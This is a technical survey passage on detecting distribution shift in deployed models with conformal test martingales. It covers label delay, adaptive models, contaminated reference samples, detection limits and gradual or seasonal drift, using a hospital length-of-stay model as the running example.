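Suppose ten patients arrive each day and the hospital learns each patient's length of stay 30 days after admission. The new discharge policy does not affect the input martingale. With the signed residual, the martingale reaches 40 after about eight patients, which is less than a day's admissions. But the alarm still comes a month after the change, and by then about 300 more patients have had misleading predictions. A better score or bet can bring the alarm forward only by hours.

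*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows the same effect for a mental-health classifier, using a detector that raises an alarm when precision falls by more than 5%. The detector reacted soon after the decline began when labels were instant, lagged by several steps when they were a week late, and never reacted when they were a month late. But the simulation lasted only 20 steps, and a month's delay took up 18 of them, so the detector had almost no time to react.

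Label delay can also invalidate the false-alarm guarantee, depending on what determines the delay. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) assigns each label an arrival time, which is infinite if the label never comes. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes constant delays, random delays, and labels whose arrival depends on the model's prediction.

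A constant delay is harmless because the labelled stream keeps its original order and only arrives later. Random delays that are independent of the data are also safe, because reordering the stream this way preserves exchangeability. After a real change, however, this mixes patients from before and after it, which weakens the evidence.

Label delays that depend on the data can create false alarms. For example, a hospital learns a patient's length of stay only at discharge, so it records short stays first. Suppose half of the patients stay 2 days and half stay 10, the model predicts 6 days for everyone, and monitoring starts with the patients admitted on day 0. From day 2 to day 9, every discharged patient has a residual of −4. Residuals of +4 first appear on day 10, and from then on they make up half of each day's discharges. The patients have not changed, but the long stays look unusual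 compared with the 40 short ones already recorded. A bettor who always uses $e = -1$ would typically reach a wealth of 20 around day 14.

The hospital can fix this by scoring patients in order of admission, each exactly 30 days after arriving, and recording any longer stay as 30 days. Each score then depends on only one patient, and the delay is constant. But the hospital has to wait 30 days for everyone, including patients who went home after two days.

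Lending is an example of selective labelling, because a lender learns about repayment only for the applicants it accepts. If the lender applies a fixed rule to each applicant separately, the accepted applicants are still exchangeable with each other, so the test is valid for them but gives no information about rejected applicants. If the lender changes the rule, the mix of accepted applicants changes too, and the martingale may raise an alarm because of the rule change.

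*WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) describes a classifier that updates itself and gets a label for only some of its batches of images. It requests a label when it is unusually confident compared with recent batches, and then picks the image whose prediction has moved furthest from that of a running average of the model. This is a sensible way to choose labels for learning, but the labelled images are not a fair sample of the stream, and the rule for which images are eligible keeps changing with the model. Anyone who also wants to run a martingale should set aside some labels for images picked at random. If a random tenth of patients get labels, the signed residual takes about 60 patients instead of 6 to reach a wealth of 20, but the guarantee holds.

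### Monitoring a model that adapts itself

A model can also respond to a shift without waiting for anyone to retrain it. Bar and colleagues use the entropy martingale for this. After each unlabelled image, their method adjusts the classifier slightly so that its entropies return to the distribution they had on clean data. The size of the correction comes from the bet. Let $u$ be the position of the new entropy among the clean ones, from 0 to 1, and let the bet be $1 + \varepsilon(u - 0.5)$, with $\varepsilon$ learned from earlier images. If the bet describes the new entropies correctly, the transformation

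$$Q(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon u^2 + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon\right)u$$

makes them uniform again. With $\varepsilon = 1$, an entropy at the 80th percentile gets a target at the 72nd, and the update nudges the classifier towards it. Without a shift $\varepsilon$ stays near 0 and the classifier hardly changes.

Earlier methods minimised the entropy, which can produce a classifier that gives the same answer to every input with complete confidence. On ImageNet-C, a large collection of corrupted photographs, Bar and colleagues raised one classifier's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4% at the highest severity, compared with 64.1% for the best entropy minimiser. For a second classifier the lead was only 0.3 points. They assume that $Y$ given $X$ stays the same, and they warn that label shift might trigger unnecessary adaptation. This can happen when some classes are harder than others, because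 a new mix of classes then changes the entropies.

Their martingale runs on the entropies of the adapted classifier, so it grows more slowly as the adaptation succeeds. They intend this, but someone who relies on the same martingale for alarms may never be alerted to a lasting change. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this and other problems in forecasting, where labels do arrive. They corrected the output of three pretrained forecasting models with an adapter that learns from each newly revealed label. They ran a conformal martingale on the adapter's forecast errors, and an alarm at a wealth of 20 triggered a protective response. They tested this setup on five public data streams, including weather, traffic and electricity use.

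All 135 runs on data without added corruption raised at least one alarm. The monitor in those runs resets its wealth after each alarm and compares each score with only the latest 250, so it had no formal guarantee. Han and colleagues therefore replayed the saved scores through a textbook martingale and ran controlled simulations without shift.

| Scores fed to the textbook martingale | Runs reaching a wealth of 20 | Expected at most, if exchangeable |
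|---|---|---|
| Simulated, separate labels for each forecast | 2 or 3 of 60 | 3 |
| Simulated, overlapping labels | 58 or 59 of 60 | 3 |
| Real streams, adapter running | 180 of 180 | 9 |
| Real streams, original models without an adapter | 45 of 45 | 2 |

The main cause of the problem in the simulations is that the forecasts overlap. Each forecast covers the next 96 time steps, so forecasts made one step apart share 95 of them, and a single unusual hour raises 96 scores in a row. Scores $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $(96-k)/96$, and Han and colleagues prove that such a sequence is not exchangeable even when the forecasting model is exactly right.

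Adaptation alone can also cause false alarms. In another simulation, the adapter's scores rose gradually while it was still estimating how noisy the data were. The monitor raised alarms in all 60 runs, compared with 1 to 3 of 60 when the noise estimate was fixed. A longer warm-up removed the alarms. On the real streams, fixing the noise estimate made no difference, and the original models' errors set off the martingale without any adapter, so much of the dependence was already in the forecast errors.

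The proposed fix is to score only forecasts that are 96 steps apart, so that no two share a label. Han and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee for a fixed and correct model. With the adapter running on real data, it cut the number of runs with false alarms from all 45 to 10 or 11, still about five times what the guarantee would allow. Some of those alarms may be correct, since real weather and traffic change. Scoring one forecast in 96 also slows detection.

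They also recommend watching the original, frozen model. The adapter adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, and its errors then looked normal. The frozen model's errors stayed at 14 to 17 times their usual level for 2,000 steps. A detector on the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps of the change in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without a change. The same detector on the adapter's errors raised no alarm in any of the 45.

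The response to an alarm can do more harm than the shift. When the protective steps included resetting part of the adapter's memory, the adapter's errors grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs. Without the reset, this happened once. The advice about frozen models applies to an entropy monitor without labels, which can run the martingale on the entropies of an unmodified copy of the classifier. These entropies are exchangeable as long as the inputs are, however much the adapted classifier changes.

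## Abrupt change and the reference sample

The idealised delays for the hospital, such as six patients for the signed residual, assume that each new patient is ranked against an unlimited record from before the change. Real records are finite. In online testing, they also come to include patients from after the change, whose scores make the next patient's score look ordinary. Shaer and colleagues call this test-time contamination.

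### How the evidence fades

Suppose the hospital has monitored $T$ patients when the new discharge policy raises the mean signed residual from 0 to 1. A patient under the new policy has a smaller residual than an earlier patient with probability 0.24, and a smaller one than another new-policy patient with probability 0.5. The p-value is the share of larger scores, so $m$ patients after the change its mean is about

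$$\frac12 - 0.26\,\frac{T}{T+m}$$

With $T = 100$, the mean is 0.24 immediately after the change, 0.37 after 100 more patients and 0.47 after 900, even though the patient distribution stays the same throughout this period.

A bettor who always uses $e = -1$ gains 0.21 in log wealth on the first patient after the change and less on each later one. By a rough calculation, the gain per patient turns into a loss after about $5.5\,T$ patients, when the bettor has added about $0.28\,T$ to log wealth. With $T = 100$ that is 28, more than the 3 needed for a wealth of 20. With $T = 10$ it is 2.8, so a typical martingale gets close to the threshold and then shrinks. With a long record, the same bet would reach a wealth of 20 after about 14 patients.

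Better bets raise the total, but only up to a limit. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the score distributions before and after the change. After $m$ new patients the reference sample is a mixture of the two, and the best bet gains the KL divergence of $P_1$ from that mixture. Adding up these gains over all later patients gives

$$\sum_{m \ge 1} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P_1 \,\Big\|\, \frac{T P_0 + m P_1}{T+m}\right) \approx T\int_0^\infty \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P_1 \,\Big\|\, \frac{P_0 + xP_1}{1+x}\right)dx = T\,\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_1)$$

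The total evidence is finite and equals the number of patients before the change, $T$, times a KL divergence. This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one that sets the initial growth rate, but both are 0.5 for this shift. With $T = 100$ the total is 50, and about 22 of it comes from the first 100 patients after the change.

The limit also follows from comparing two streams. In the first, the policy changes after $T$ patients. In the second, every patient comes under the new policy, so the data are exchangeable and the bettor's expected wealth stays at 1. The bettor's expected log wealth in the first stream therefore cannot exceed the KL divergence between the streams. They differ only in their first $T$ patients, so this bound equals $T\,\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_1)$, however long monitoring lasts and however the bettor learns.

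### Changes that no valid test can reliably detect

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas turn this comparison into an impossibility result. They consider any detector whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α for every distribution in some convex class (one that contains every mixture of its members). The change happens at a fixed time $T$. Then for every old distribution, there are new ones for which the probability of ever detecting the change is at most α or arbitrarily close to it. If the new distribution produces only observations that were possible before, the probability of ever detecting the change is below 1. The result also covers detectors that use the full data instead of ranks.

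The first part holds because the new distribution can be very close to the old one. The first $T$ observations then look almost as if they came from the new distribution, in which case there would be no change to detect. Monitoring for longer adds information only about the new distribution. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore prove their results on optimal delay for changes that come later and later, so that the number of observations from the old distribution grows too.

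Kuang and Xia put a number on the limit for a reference sample of $n$ observations. Even someone who watched an infinite stream, and so knew the new distribution $Q$ exactly, would still have to decide from the $n$ reference observations whether they came from $Q$ or from something else. No valid test can have a higher chance of detection than the best test of that question. If the old distribution is $N(0,1)$ and the new one is $N(\mu,1)$, the ceiling is

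$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n}\,|\mu| - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With 100 reference observations, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations and α = 0.05, this is $\Phi(1 - 1.645)$, or about 26%.

| Reference observations | Shift of 0.1 | Shift of 0.25 | Shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 20% | 47% |
| 100 | 26% | 80% | over 99.9% |
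| 1,000 | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An 80% ceiling for the smallest shift requires about 620 reference observations. These figures assume unlimited monitoring and a test designed for this pair of normal distributions, so a real martingale will do worse. The ceiling also applies to an online martingale, with $T$ in place of $n$.

### Cold starts

If the change comes before monitoring begins, $T$ is zero and the monitored data contain no evidence of the change. The new patients are exchangeable with each other, so the probability of an alarm is at most the usual false-alarm probability, even if the model was trained on quite different patients.

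*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, gives an example of label shift that most martingales missed. When a classifier tuned for a population with 25% of observations in class 1 was applied to a population with 75%, its accuracy fell by more than 10%. In the cold-start version, all the monitored data came from the new population, and the 50 martingales did not grow. In the warm-start version, 100 observations from the old population came first, and the martingales did better, but only a small fraction detected the shift.

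The limit on total evidence only partly explains the warm-start failures. A score that recorded the true label would preserve a KL divergence of 0.55 per old observation, or 55 over all 100. But the score in the simulation gives every correctly classified observation the same value, so the martingale can grow only through errors. Suppose the error rate rose from 10% to 20% and the score recorded only whether the classifier was wrong. Then the 100 old observations would provide about 3.7 units of log wealth, barely more than the 3 needed for a wealth of 20, and an imperfect bet would lose some of that.

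A hospital can avoid a cold start by putting held-out patients from the old population at the front of the stream.

### Late changes

A long record causes the opposite problem. The p-values are uniform before the change, and Eliades and Papadopoulos (2021) prove in *A Betting Function for addressing Concept Drift with Conformal Martingales* that any nonzero bet then drives the wealth to zero. Betting with $e = -1$ throughout lowers log wealth by an average of 0.045 per patient, so after 1,000 patients the typical wealth is about 10<sup>−20</sup>.

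After the policy change, the bettor has to win back all of this loss. By the same rough calculation as before, that takes about 230 patients, and reaching 20 brings the total to about 250. If the change comes after 10,000 patients, the delay is over 2,300 patients. The delay grows in proportion to $T$ because the loss and the reference sample both do.

For weaker shifts, the lost wealth and the contamination can together prevent an alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas take observations that are uniform between 0 and 1 until the change and afterwards have a density proportional to $e^u$. The bettor uses this density as the betting function, which is the best possible bet while the reference sample is still clean. They prove that if no alarm comes before the change, the delay is almost certain to exceed 9% of $T$ when $T$ is large. The true position looks worse than this bound, because the bettor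 loses about $0.041\,T$ in log wealth before the change and regains only about $0.016\,T$ afterwards before contamination makes the bet start losing again. Spreading the money over several bets does not help either. In another of their examples, half the stake is on the right bet and half on one in the opposite direction, and the delay still grows at least in proportion to $T$.

Restarts, meaning a new bet at every observation, solve most of the problem, because each bet's share of the stake sits idle until its start. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give the bet that starts at observation $k$ the share

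$$w_k = \frac{1}{\log(e+k-1)} - \frac{1}{\log(e+k)}$$

where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. These shares add up to 1, so the guarantee against false alarms still holds. The table compares how much log wealth each approach has to make up after the change, on top of the 3 needed for an alarm.

| Patients before the change | Always betting with $e = -1$ | Restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
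| 1,000 | 45 | 10.8 |
| 10,000 | 452 | 13.7 |

Restarting slows the detection of early changes but can greatly speed up the detection of late ones. In the simulation with a normal mean rising by 1.2, the restarted detector caught the latest change tried about 350 times faster than the ordinary martingale. The real ratio could be larger, because Bhattacharyya and Ramdas stopped watching each stream after $5T$ further observations and counted a miss as a delay of that length.

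Eliades and Papadopoulos propose another remedy, the Cautious bet. It works as if there were two bettors. The first bets on every p-value. The second copies the first one's bets only when the first one's wealth is more than 100 times its lowest value in the last 5,000 observations, and otherwise sits out. Sitting out is a fair bet and the decision uses only past p-values, so Ville's inequality still applies. A lucky run can make the second bettor start betting before any change, so it still loses some wealth, but much more slowly than the first.

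The method was tested on a stream where the label depends on whether a single input exceeds 0.5, and where this cut-off moves to 0.55 after 10,000 monitored observations. A histogram bet detected the change in none of ten runs without the Cautious rule and in seven with it. A kernel bet, which uses a smoothed density of past p-values, detected it in three runs without the rule and eight with it. The average delays were still above 12,000 observations. By then, post-change scores made up more than half of the reference sample, which weakened the evidence of the change even though the rule had preserved the martingale's wealth.

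The rule greatly shortened the delay where the change was larger. On STAGGER streams, where the labelling rule changes every 10,000 observations, the average delay of a 15-bin histogram fell from 241 to 70. On SEA streams, with 250,000 observations between changes, it fell from about 6,500 to 830. A five-bin histogram detected no SEA changes, with or without the rule.

### Fixing the model

Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues proposed inductive conformal martingales in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017). They train the scoring model once, on the first observations of the stream, and use it to score everything that follows, so post-change data cannot alter the model. Eliades and Papadopoulos use the same design, and in their version each new score still joins the reference sample. This keeps the exact guarantee of online testing, a false-alarm probability of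 at most α, but lets post-change scores contaminate the sample. On the STAGGER streams, their inductive martingales without the Cautious rule took between 137 and 241 observations to detect a change.

### Fixing the reference sample

Keeping post-change scores out of the reference sample requires fixing the sample, but this makes the p-values dependent. If the 100 reference patients happen to have slightly short stays, later patients will look slightly strange, and a bettor can learn this and profit even without a shift. The average position of new scores in a reference sample of size $n$ typically differs from 1/2 by about $1/\sqrt{12n}$, which is 0.029 for 100 patients. A linear bettor who finds the best stake gains about $1/(2n)$ in log wealth per patient. After roughly 600 patients, the wealth reaches 20 and raises a false alarm.

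Shaer and colleagues deal with this by charging for the uncertainty. Let $u$ be the share of reference scores that are at most as large as the new one. Their conditional conformal martingale multiplies the wealth by

$$1 + \kappa\left(\eta\,(u - \tfrac12) - |\eta|\,\epsilon\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the stake, positive for a bet on high scores, and $\kappa = 1/(\tfrac12 + \epsilon)$ keeps the multiplier from going below zero. The charge $\epsilon$ is the half-width of an error band around the reference sample's cumulative distribution. A standard choice is

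$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The true distribution then lies inside the band with probability at least $1-\delta$. Whenever it does, the bet has no expected profit under exchangeability.

Neither the charge nor the profit shrinks after a change, because the reference sample stays clean. But the bettor can profit only if the average position moves more than $\epsilon$ from 1/2. With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 reference observations, $\epsilon$ is 0.039, so a shift in a normal mean typically has to exceed 0.14 standard deviations. With 100 observations, it has to exceed 0.44. This explains the test's long delays on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs when there were few clean images. Kuang and Xia used δ = 0.05 in that experiment, which makes $\epsilon$ 0.30 with 20 clean images and 0.19 with 50.

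### What the conditional guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues give two bounds on the chance that the conditional martingale ever raises a false alarm. The chance is at most α for a reference sample that fits the band, and at most $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\delta$ over all reference samples. The second bound is 14.5% for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. Setting both α and δ to 0.025 brings it below 5%, but widens the band and raises the threshold.

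The band is conservative in practice, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in simulations with normal data. But Kuang and Xia found two cases where the rate exceeds α. The first is contrived, with five reference observations, δ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, and has a false-alarm probability of at least 1.2%. The second matters more and occurs when every score is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The released code then raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs, each within 200 observations. It counts ties in full, so a score of 0 gets a position near 1/2 and a score of 1 gets a position of 1, and the average is 0.75 although nothing has changed. A hospital that records only whether patients have a fever would have this problem and would need to break ties at random.

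No useful test can have the stronger guarantee that the false-alarm probability is at most 5% for the hospital's actual reference sample, whatever the underlying distribution. Kuang and Xia prove that such a test would have at most a 5% chance of detecting any change. For any reference sample and any new distribution $Q$, a distribution almost identical to $Q$, with a tiny extra probability on the exact values in the sample, could have produced that sample. The test must therefore have at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm on a stream from this distribution, and so also on a stream from $Q$. A useful guarantee must allow for some unlucky reference samples, either through a δ or by averaging over reference samples.

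### The exact law of the next rank

Kuang and Xia average over them. Their predictive rank martingale does not bound the dependence between fixed-reference ranks but calculates it. The $n$ reference scores divide the line into $n+1$ gaps. Under exchangeability, the next score falls into gap $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1 + N_j}{n + t}$$

where $t$ is the number of the new observation and $N_j$ is how many earlier monitored scores fell into that gap. For example, four reference errors of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 4 days make five gaps, and the first new error is equally likely to fall into any of them. If it is 3 days, the gap between 1.5 and 4 has a probability of 2/6 for the next error and each other gap has 1/6. A gap that has already caught a patient is more likely to be one that catches many.

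The bettor chooses a feature, such as the order or dispersion feature, and bets on how far it will exceed its average under these probabilities. The bet is exactly fair, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α for any score distribution and any size of reference sample. Kuang and Xia broke ties at random in the simulation with scores of 0 and 1, and the false alarm rate was 3.4%.

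Evidence fades for this martingale too. As post-change scores pile up in some gaps, the formula assigns those gaps a higher probability, and the average profit per unit of stake shrinks by the factor $(n+1)/(n+t)$. With 100 reference observations, it halves after about 100 new ones, just as in online testing. Some shrinkage is unavoidable because the power ceiling applies to every valid test. This martingale's lead over the ordinary one on the CIFAR-10 photographs therefore cannot come from a clean reference sample alone. The ordinary martingale in that comparison was limited to half the stake per bet, so it was probably still far from the threshold when the corrupted images began to outnumber the clean ones.

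The table shows how many observations after the change each method needed to detect it in 80% of 1,000 simulated streams. All tests used α = 0.05 and 1,000 reference observations from $N(0,1)$. The ordinary martingale added each new observation to its reference sample.

| Change in the mean | Predictive rank, order feature | Conditional martingale | Ordinary martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at the start | 24 | 30 | 37 |
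| 2, at the start | 11 | 13 | 19 |
| 2, from observation 200 | 27 | 34 | 38 |
| 2, from observation 600 | 43 | 55 | 61 |
| 2, from observation 4,000 | 113 | 147 | 167 |

All three take longer to detect a change that comes late. For the predictive rank martingale, Kuang and Xia prove that, with a large enough reference sample, the delay grows no faster than about the square root of the number of observations before the change. The measured delays fit this bound. When the change moves from observation 200 to observation 4,000, a twentyfold increase, the delay grows by a factor of 4.2, close to the square root of 20, which is about 4.5. The loss is smaller than with a fixed stake because the stake adapts and stays near zero while there is nothing to bet on. After the change, the bettor needs time to raise it again.

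### Restarts with a fixed reference

The conditional martingale of Shaer and colleagues handles quiet periods with settings that the user has to choose. It sets stakes below a cut-off to zero and places no bets during a warm-up. A higher cut-off saves wealth before the change but delays the reaction after it, and the best value depends on when the change will happen.

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a version without these settings. It treats the stake as an investment in three assets: cash, a full bet on high scores and a full bet on low scores, with the charge for the error band deducted from each bet. The method starts a new portfolio at every observation and keeps that portfolio's money in cash until then. Each portfolio averages over all fixed ways of dividing money among the three assets, weighting each division by what it would have earned since the portfolio began. The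 user chooses only α, δ and the type of band, and the validity guarantee is the same as for the original conditional martingale.

If the change comes after $t_0$ observations, not knowing when it will come lowers log wealth by about $\log t_0 + 2\log\log t_0$, or 12.5 when $t_0$ is 4,000. Liu and colleagues prove that a delay of order $\log t_0$ is unavoidable for any detector that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even when both distributions are known.

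Their simulations compare the two versions when the mean of a normal distribution rises by 1. The original's median delay was 24 observations when the change came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000. For the later change, the new version detected 90% of the changes within 72 observations, against 245 for the original. On corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, shown after 8,000 clean ones and with 1,000 reference images, the median delay was 51 for the new version and 245 for the original. The new version takes more computing time because the number of portfolios grows with the stream. A direct calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the stream's length, and a faster algorithm reduces this to slightly more than the square.

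Restarts do not narrow the error band. With 100 reference patients and δ = 0.1, a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in the mean residual still typically lies inside the band, so the new version would usually miss the change however long the hospital kept monitoring. The power ceiling for that case is 91%, so the band accounts for most of the missed detections. A predictive rank martingale does not lose power this way, and it could also use restarts, since betting nothing until a chosen start is always fair.

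## Gradual drift

An abrupt shift has a clear change point, and online testing has to detect it before post-change data fills the reference sample. In a gradual drift, which has no clear change point, each patient is only slightly more unusual than the last, so no single p-value stands out. But the newest patients keep differing from the average of the past, because that average always lags behind the drift.

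Eliades and Papadopoulos (2024), in *ICM Ensemble with Novel Betting Functions for Concept Drift*, distinguish gradual from incremental drift. In gradual drift, a growing share of observations comes from the new distribution, as when hospital wards adopt a discharge policy one after another. In incremental drift, the distribution moves through intermediate stages, as when every patient's hospital stay gets a little longer each week. Below, "drift" means either form.

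### A mean that rises steadily

Suppose the hospital's model stays fixed and the mean signed residual rises by $d = 0.03$ with every patient, starting with the first one monitored. Patient $t$'s residual is then distributed as $N(dt, 1)$. For an earlier patient $i$, the difference between patient $i$'s residual and patient $t$'s is normal with mean $-d(t-i)$ and variance 2, so patient $i$ has the larger residual with probability $\Phi(-d(t-i)/\sqrt2)$.

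If there are no data from before the drift, the mean p-value is the average of these probabilities over all past times, with the new patient's tie with itself counting as one half:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = \frac1t \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \Phi\!\left(-\frac{dk}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is how many patients ago the comparison patient arrived, and the $k=0$ term is the tie. With a large fixed reference sample from before the drift, every comparison is with a residual of mean 0, and the mean p-value is $\Phi(-dt/\sqrt2)$.

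| Patient | Online, no earlier data | Online, 1,000 earlier patients | Large fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

Early in the drift, the average past patient lies halfway between the start of the drift and the current patient, so the mean p-value in the first column is only half as far from 0.5 as in the last. A well-chosen linear bet's growth rate depends on the square of that distance, so evidence builds up about a quarter as fast. By a rough calculation, a bettor who uses $e=-1$ from the start reaches a wealth of 20 after about 52 patients with no earlier data and about 33 with the large fixed reference.

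Later, patients from long ago almost never have a larger residual than the newest patient, so the expected number of larger residuals levels off at about 19 while the reference sample keeps growing. The mean online p-value is then about $19/t$, which keeps falling toward 0 as long as the drift lasts. A continuing drift is therefore detectable even from a cold start, unlike the completed shift in the cold-start simulation from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*.

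Once the new scores exceed every score in a fixed reference sample, their ranks cannot rise any further and no longer show whether the drift is continuing.

### When the drift stops

If the mean stops rising after patient 100 and stays at 3, the online p-values move back towards 0.5, as they do after a jump. Their mean is 0.34 for patient 200 and 0.47 for patient 1,000. With a fixed reference, the mean p-value stays at 0.02.

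As after a jump, the total evidence is finite. Its limit is the KL divergence between the real stream and one in which every patient has a mean residual of 3:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{99} \frac{(dk)^2}{2} \approx 148$$

This is far more than the 3 needed for an alarm, but the sum grows with the cube of the drift's length. If the drift lasts only 20 patients and ends at a mean of 0.6, the limit is 1.1, so a short drift at the start of monitoring can go undetected forever.

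A phased-in policy behaves similarly. Suppose the share of patients under the new discharge policy rises by one percentage point per patient until it reaches 100%. Throughout the change, the mean p-value from online ranking without earlier data is half as far below 0.5 as the one from a large fixed reference. At the end of the change, the mean is 0.37 for online ranking and 0.24 for the fixed reference. From then on, the online mean returns to 0.5.

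### How long detection takes

The KL divergence of patient $s$ from the old distribution is $(ds)^2/2$. Adding this up over $t$ patients gives about $d^2t^3/6$, so a bettor who knew the old distribution and the slope would reach a wealth of $1/\alpha$ after about

$$\left(\frac{6\log(1/\alpha)}{d^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

patients. Halving the slope multiplies this delay by only 1.6, whereas halving the size of a jump quadruples the delay.

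Shaer and colleagues tested drifts of this kind on normal data with mean $\lambda t$ at step $t$, using 1,000 reference observations. Kuang and Xia reran the experiment over 100 steps with 1,000 repetitions. The table gives the number of observations each method needed to detect the drift in 80% of runs at the 5% level, alongside the formula's result.

| Slope $\lambda$ | Formula | Predictive rank, order feature | Half order, half dispersion | Conditional martingale | Ordinary martingale |
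|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 43 | 68 | 71 | 77 | 76 |
| 0.03 | 27 | 44 | 46 | 49 | 52 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 33 | 35 | 37 | 40 |

The measured times follow the predicted scaling closely. They are 1.6 to 1.7 times the values given by the formula for the order feature, partly because the bettor has to learn the direction and size of the bet. A slower drift takes longer to detect, but the mean has moved less by the time it is detected, about 1.0 standard deviations at the lowest slope and 1.65 at the highest.

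The ordinary martingale adds new scores to its reference sample, but this contamination hurts it less here than might be expected. It starts with 1,000 old scores, so after 100 steps new ones make up only 9% of the sample. At the lowest slope it ties with the conditional martingale of Shaer and colleagues, whose correction for uncertainty is largest relative to the signal when the signal is weak. With this reference sample, the conditional martingale can be expected to grow only from about the tenth observation at the lowest slope, and from about the third at the highest. The experiment does not cover drift that begins after a long quiet period, or drift with little earlier data.

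In an older experiment, Ho and Wechsler generated 100,000 observations in two classes and rotated the boundary between them every 1,000 observations. In the version they called "gradual", they kept the boundary within 60 degrees of a fixed direction, and their martingale detected a smaller share of the changes than when any angle was possible. But the boundary did not move between rotations, so the result concerns small jumps rather than gradual drift.

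### Drift in real streams

The literature on inductive conformal martingales has little direct evidence about gradual drift. The standard synthetic streams, STAGGER and SEA, change suddenly, and nobody knows when or how the real streams change. In 2021, Eliades and Papadopoulos ran their method on 45,312 half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market, where a classifier predicted whether the price was above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. They retrained the classifier on 300 records after each alarm. The average number of alarms ranged from 84 to 146, depending on the bet.

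The bet with the most alarms raised one per 310 records, barely more than the number needed to train a new classifier. Steady drift could cause alarms this frequent, but so could the similarity between neighbouring half-hours, which breaks exchangeability even without drift. This bet also had the highest accuracy, 75.9%, but more alarms did not always help. Two other bets raised 84 and 116 alarms, and both had an accuracy of 73.5%.

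After an alarm, the method in Eliades and Papadopoulos's 2024 study collects training data starting from the point where the wealth was last below a chosen level, so a lower level means an earlier start. For one bet on the electricity data, lowering the level from 100 to 10 raised accuracy from 75.1% to 75.8%, but lowering it further to 2 reduced accuracy to 74.9%. Eliades and Papadopoulos suggest that the data drift gradually, so the earliest observations come from an outdated distribution. This explanation is plausible, but another bet did best with the level at 100, and in an ensemble of ten classifiers the choice of level changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

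Under the steady drift, a model trained on the latest 100 patients describes, on average, a patient from about 50 places back, whose mean residual is 1.5 lower than the current patient's. Training on more past patients would reduce random error but make the model more out of date.

### A model that follows the drift

If the hospital updates its model along the way, the residuals may hardly show the drift. Suppose that after every patient the model moves its prediction by a share $\gamma$ of its latest error. Each new patient widens the gap between the true mean and the prediction by $d$, and each update closes a share $\gamma$ of it. The gap therefore settles at

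$$\frac{d}{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a slope of 0.03, the mean residual rises to 0.3 and stays there, even though the mean stay is 30 units longer after 1,000 patients than at the start. This is a small jump compared with a long record of residuals from before the drift, and by the idealised formula a martingale needs about 70 patients to detect it. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the mean residual rises to only 0.06 and the martingale needs about 2,200 patients. Without the earlier record, there is almost nothing to detect, because the residuals soon have nearly the same distribution from one patient to the next.

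The lack of an alarm is mostly justified for the predictions, since with $\gamma = 0.1$ the 90% intervals still cover about 88% of patients. But the hospital also needs to know that stays are getting longer, because it will run out of beds. It can detect this by running a second martingale on the stays themselves or on the residuals of an unmodified copy of the model, the remedy that Han and colleagues recommend for adaptive forecasters.

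Updating also weakens the false-alarm guarantee, because successive residuals are correlated even when nothing drifts. The correlation is −0.05 with $\gamma = 0.1$ and −0.25 with $\gamma = 0.5$.

Vovk and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping the model unchanged until an alarm. A drift then produces a series of alarms, and their spacing roughly indicates how fast the drift is. Prinster and colleagues let their monitor adapt, but their input martingale can still reveal a drift in the inputs.

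### Seasons

Seasonal change is a drift that reverses. Suppose the mean residual cycles each year between −1 in summer and 1 in winter, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 around that mean. After several years, the online reference sample contains every season in equal proportion. The mean p-value is then about 0.27 in midwinter and 0.73 in midsummer, but a histogram of a full year's p-values is flat.

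A bettor who always uses $e=-1$ gains in winter and loses in summer. Over the year, this bettor loses 0.045 in log wealth per patient, exactly as if there were no seasons. The evidence of the seasons is in the order of the p-values. A bettor who uses $e=-1$ in the colder half of the year and $e=1$ in the warmer half gains about 0.12 per patient. These bets are valid because the calendar is known in advance. The Simple Jumper can also profit, since at ten patients a day the seasons change much more slowly than it moves money between its accounts.

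An alarm caused by the seasons is correct, because a seasonal stream isn't exchangeable, but it doesn't help a hospital that already expects a winter peak. The hospital wants to know whether this winter is worse than earlier ones. If the winter peak rises from 1 to 1.5, the mean p-value at the peak falls from 0.27 to 0.17, and a bettor who sees only low p-values can't easily tell a bad winter from an ordinary one.

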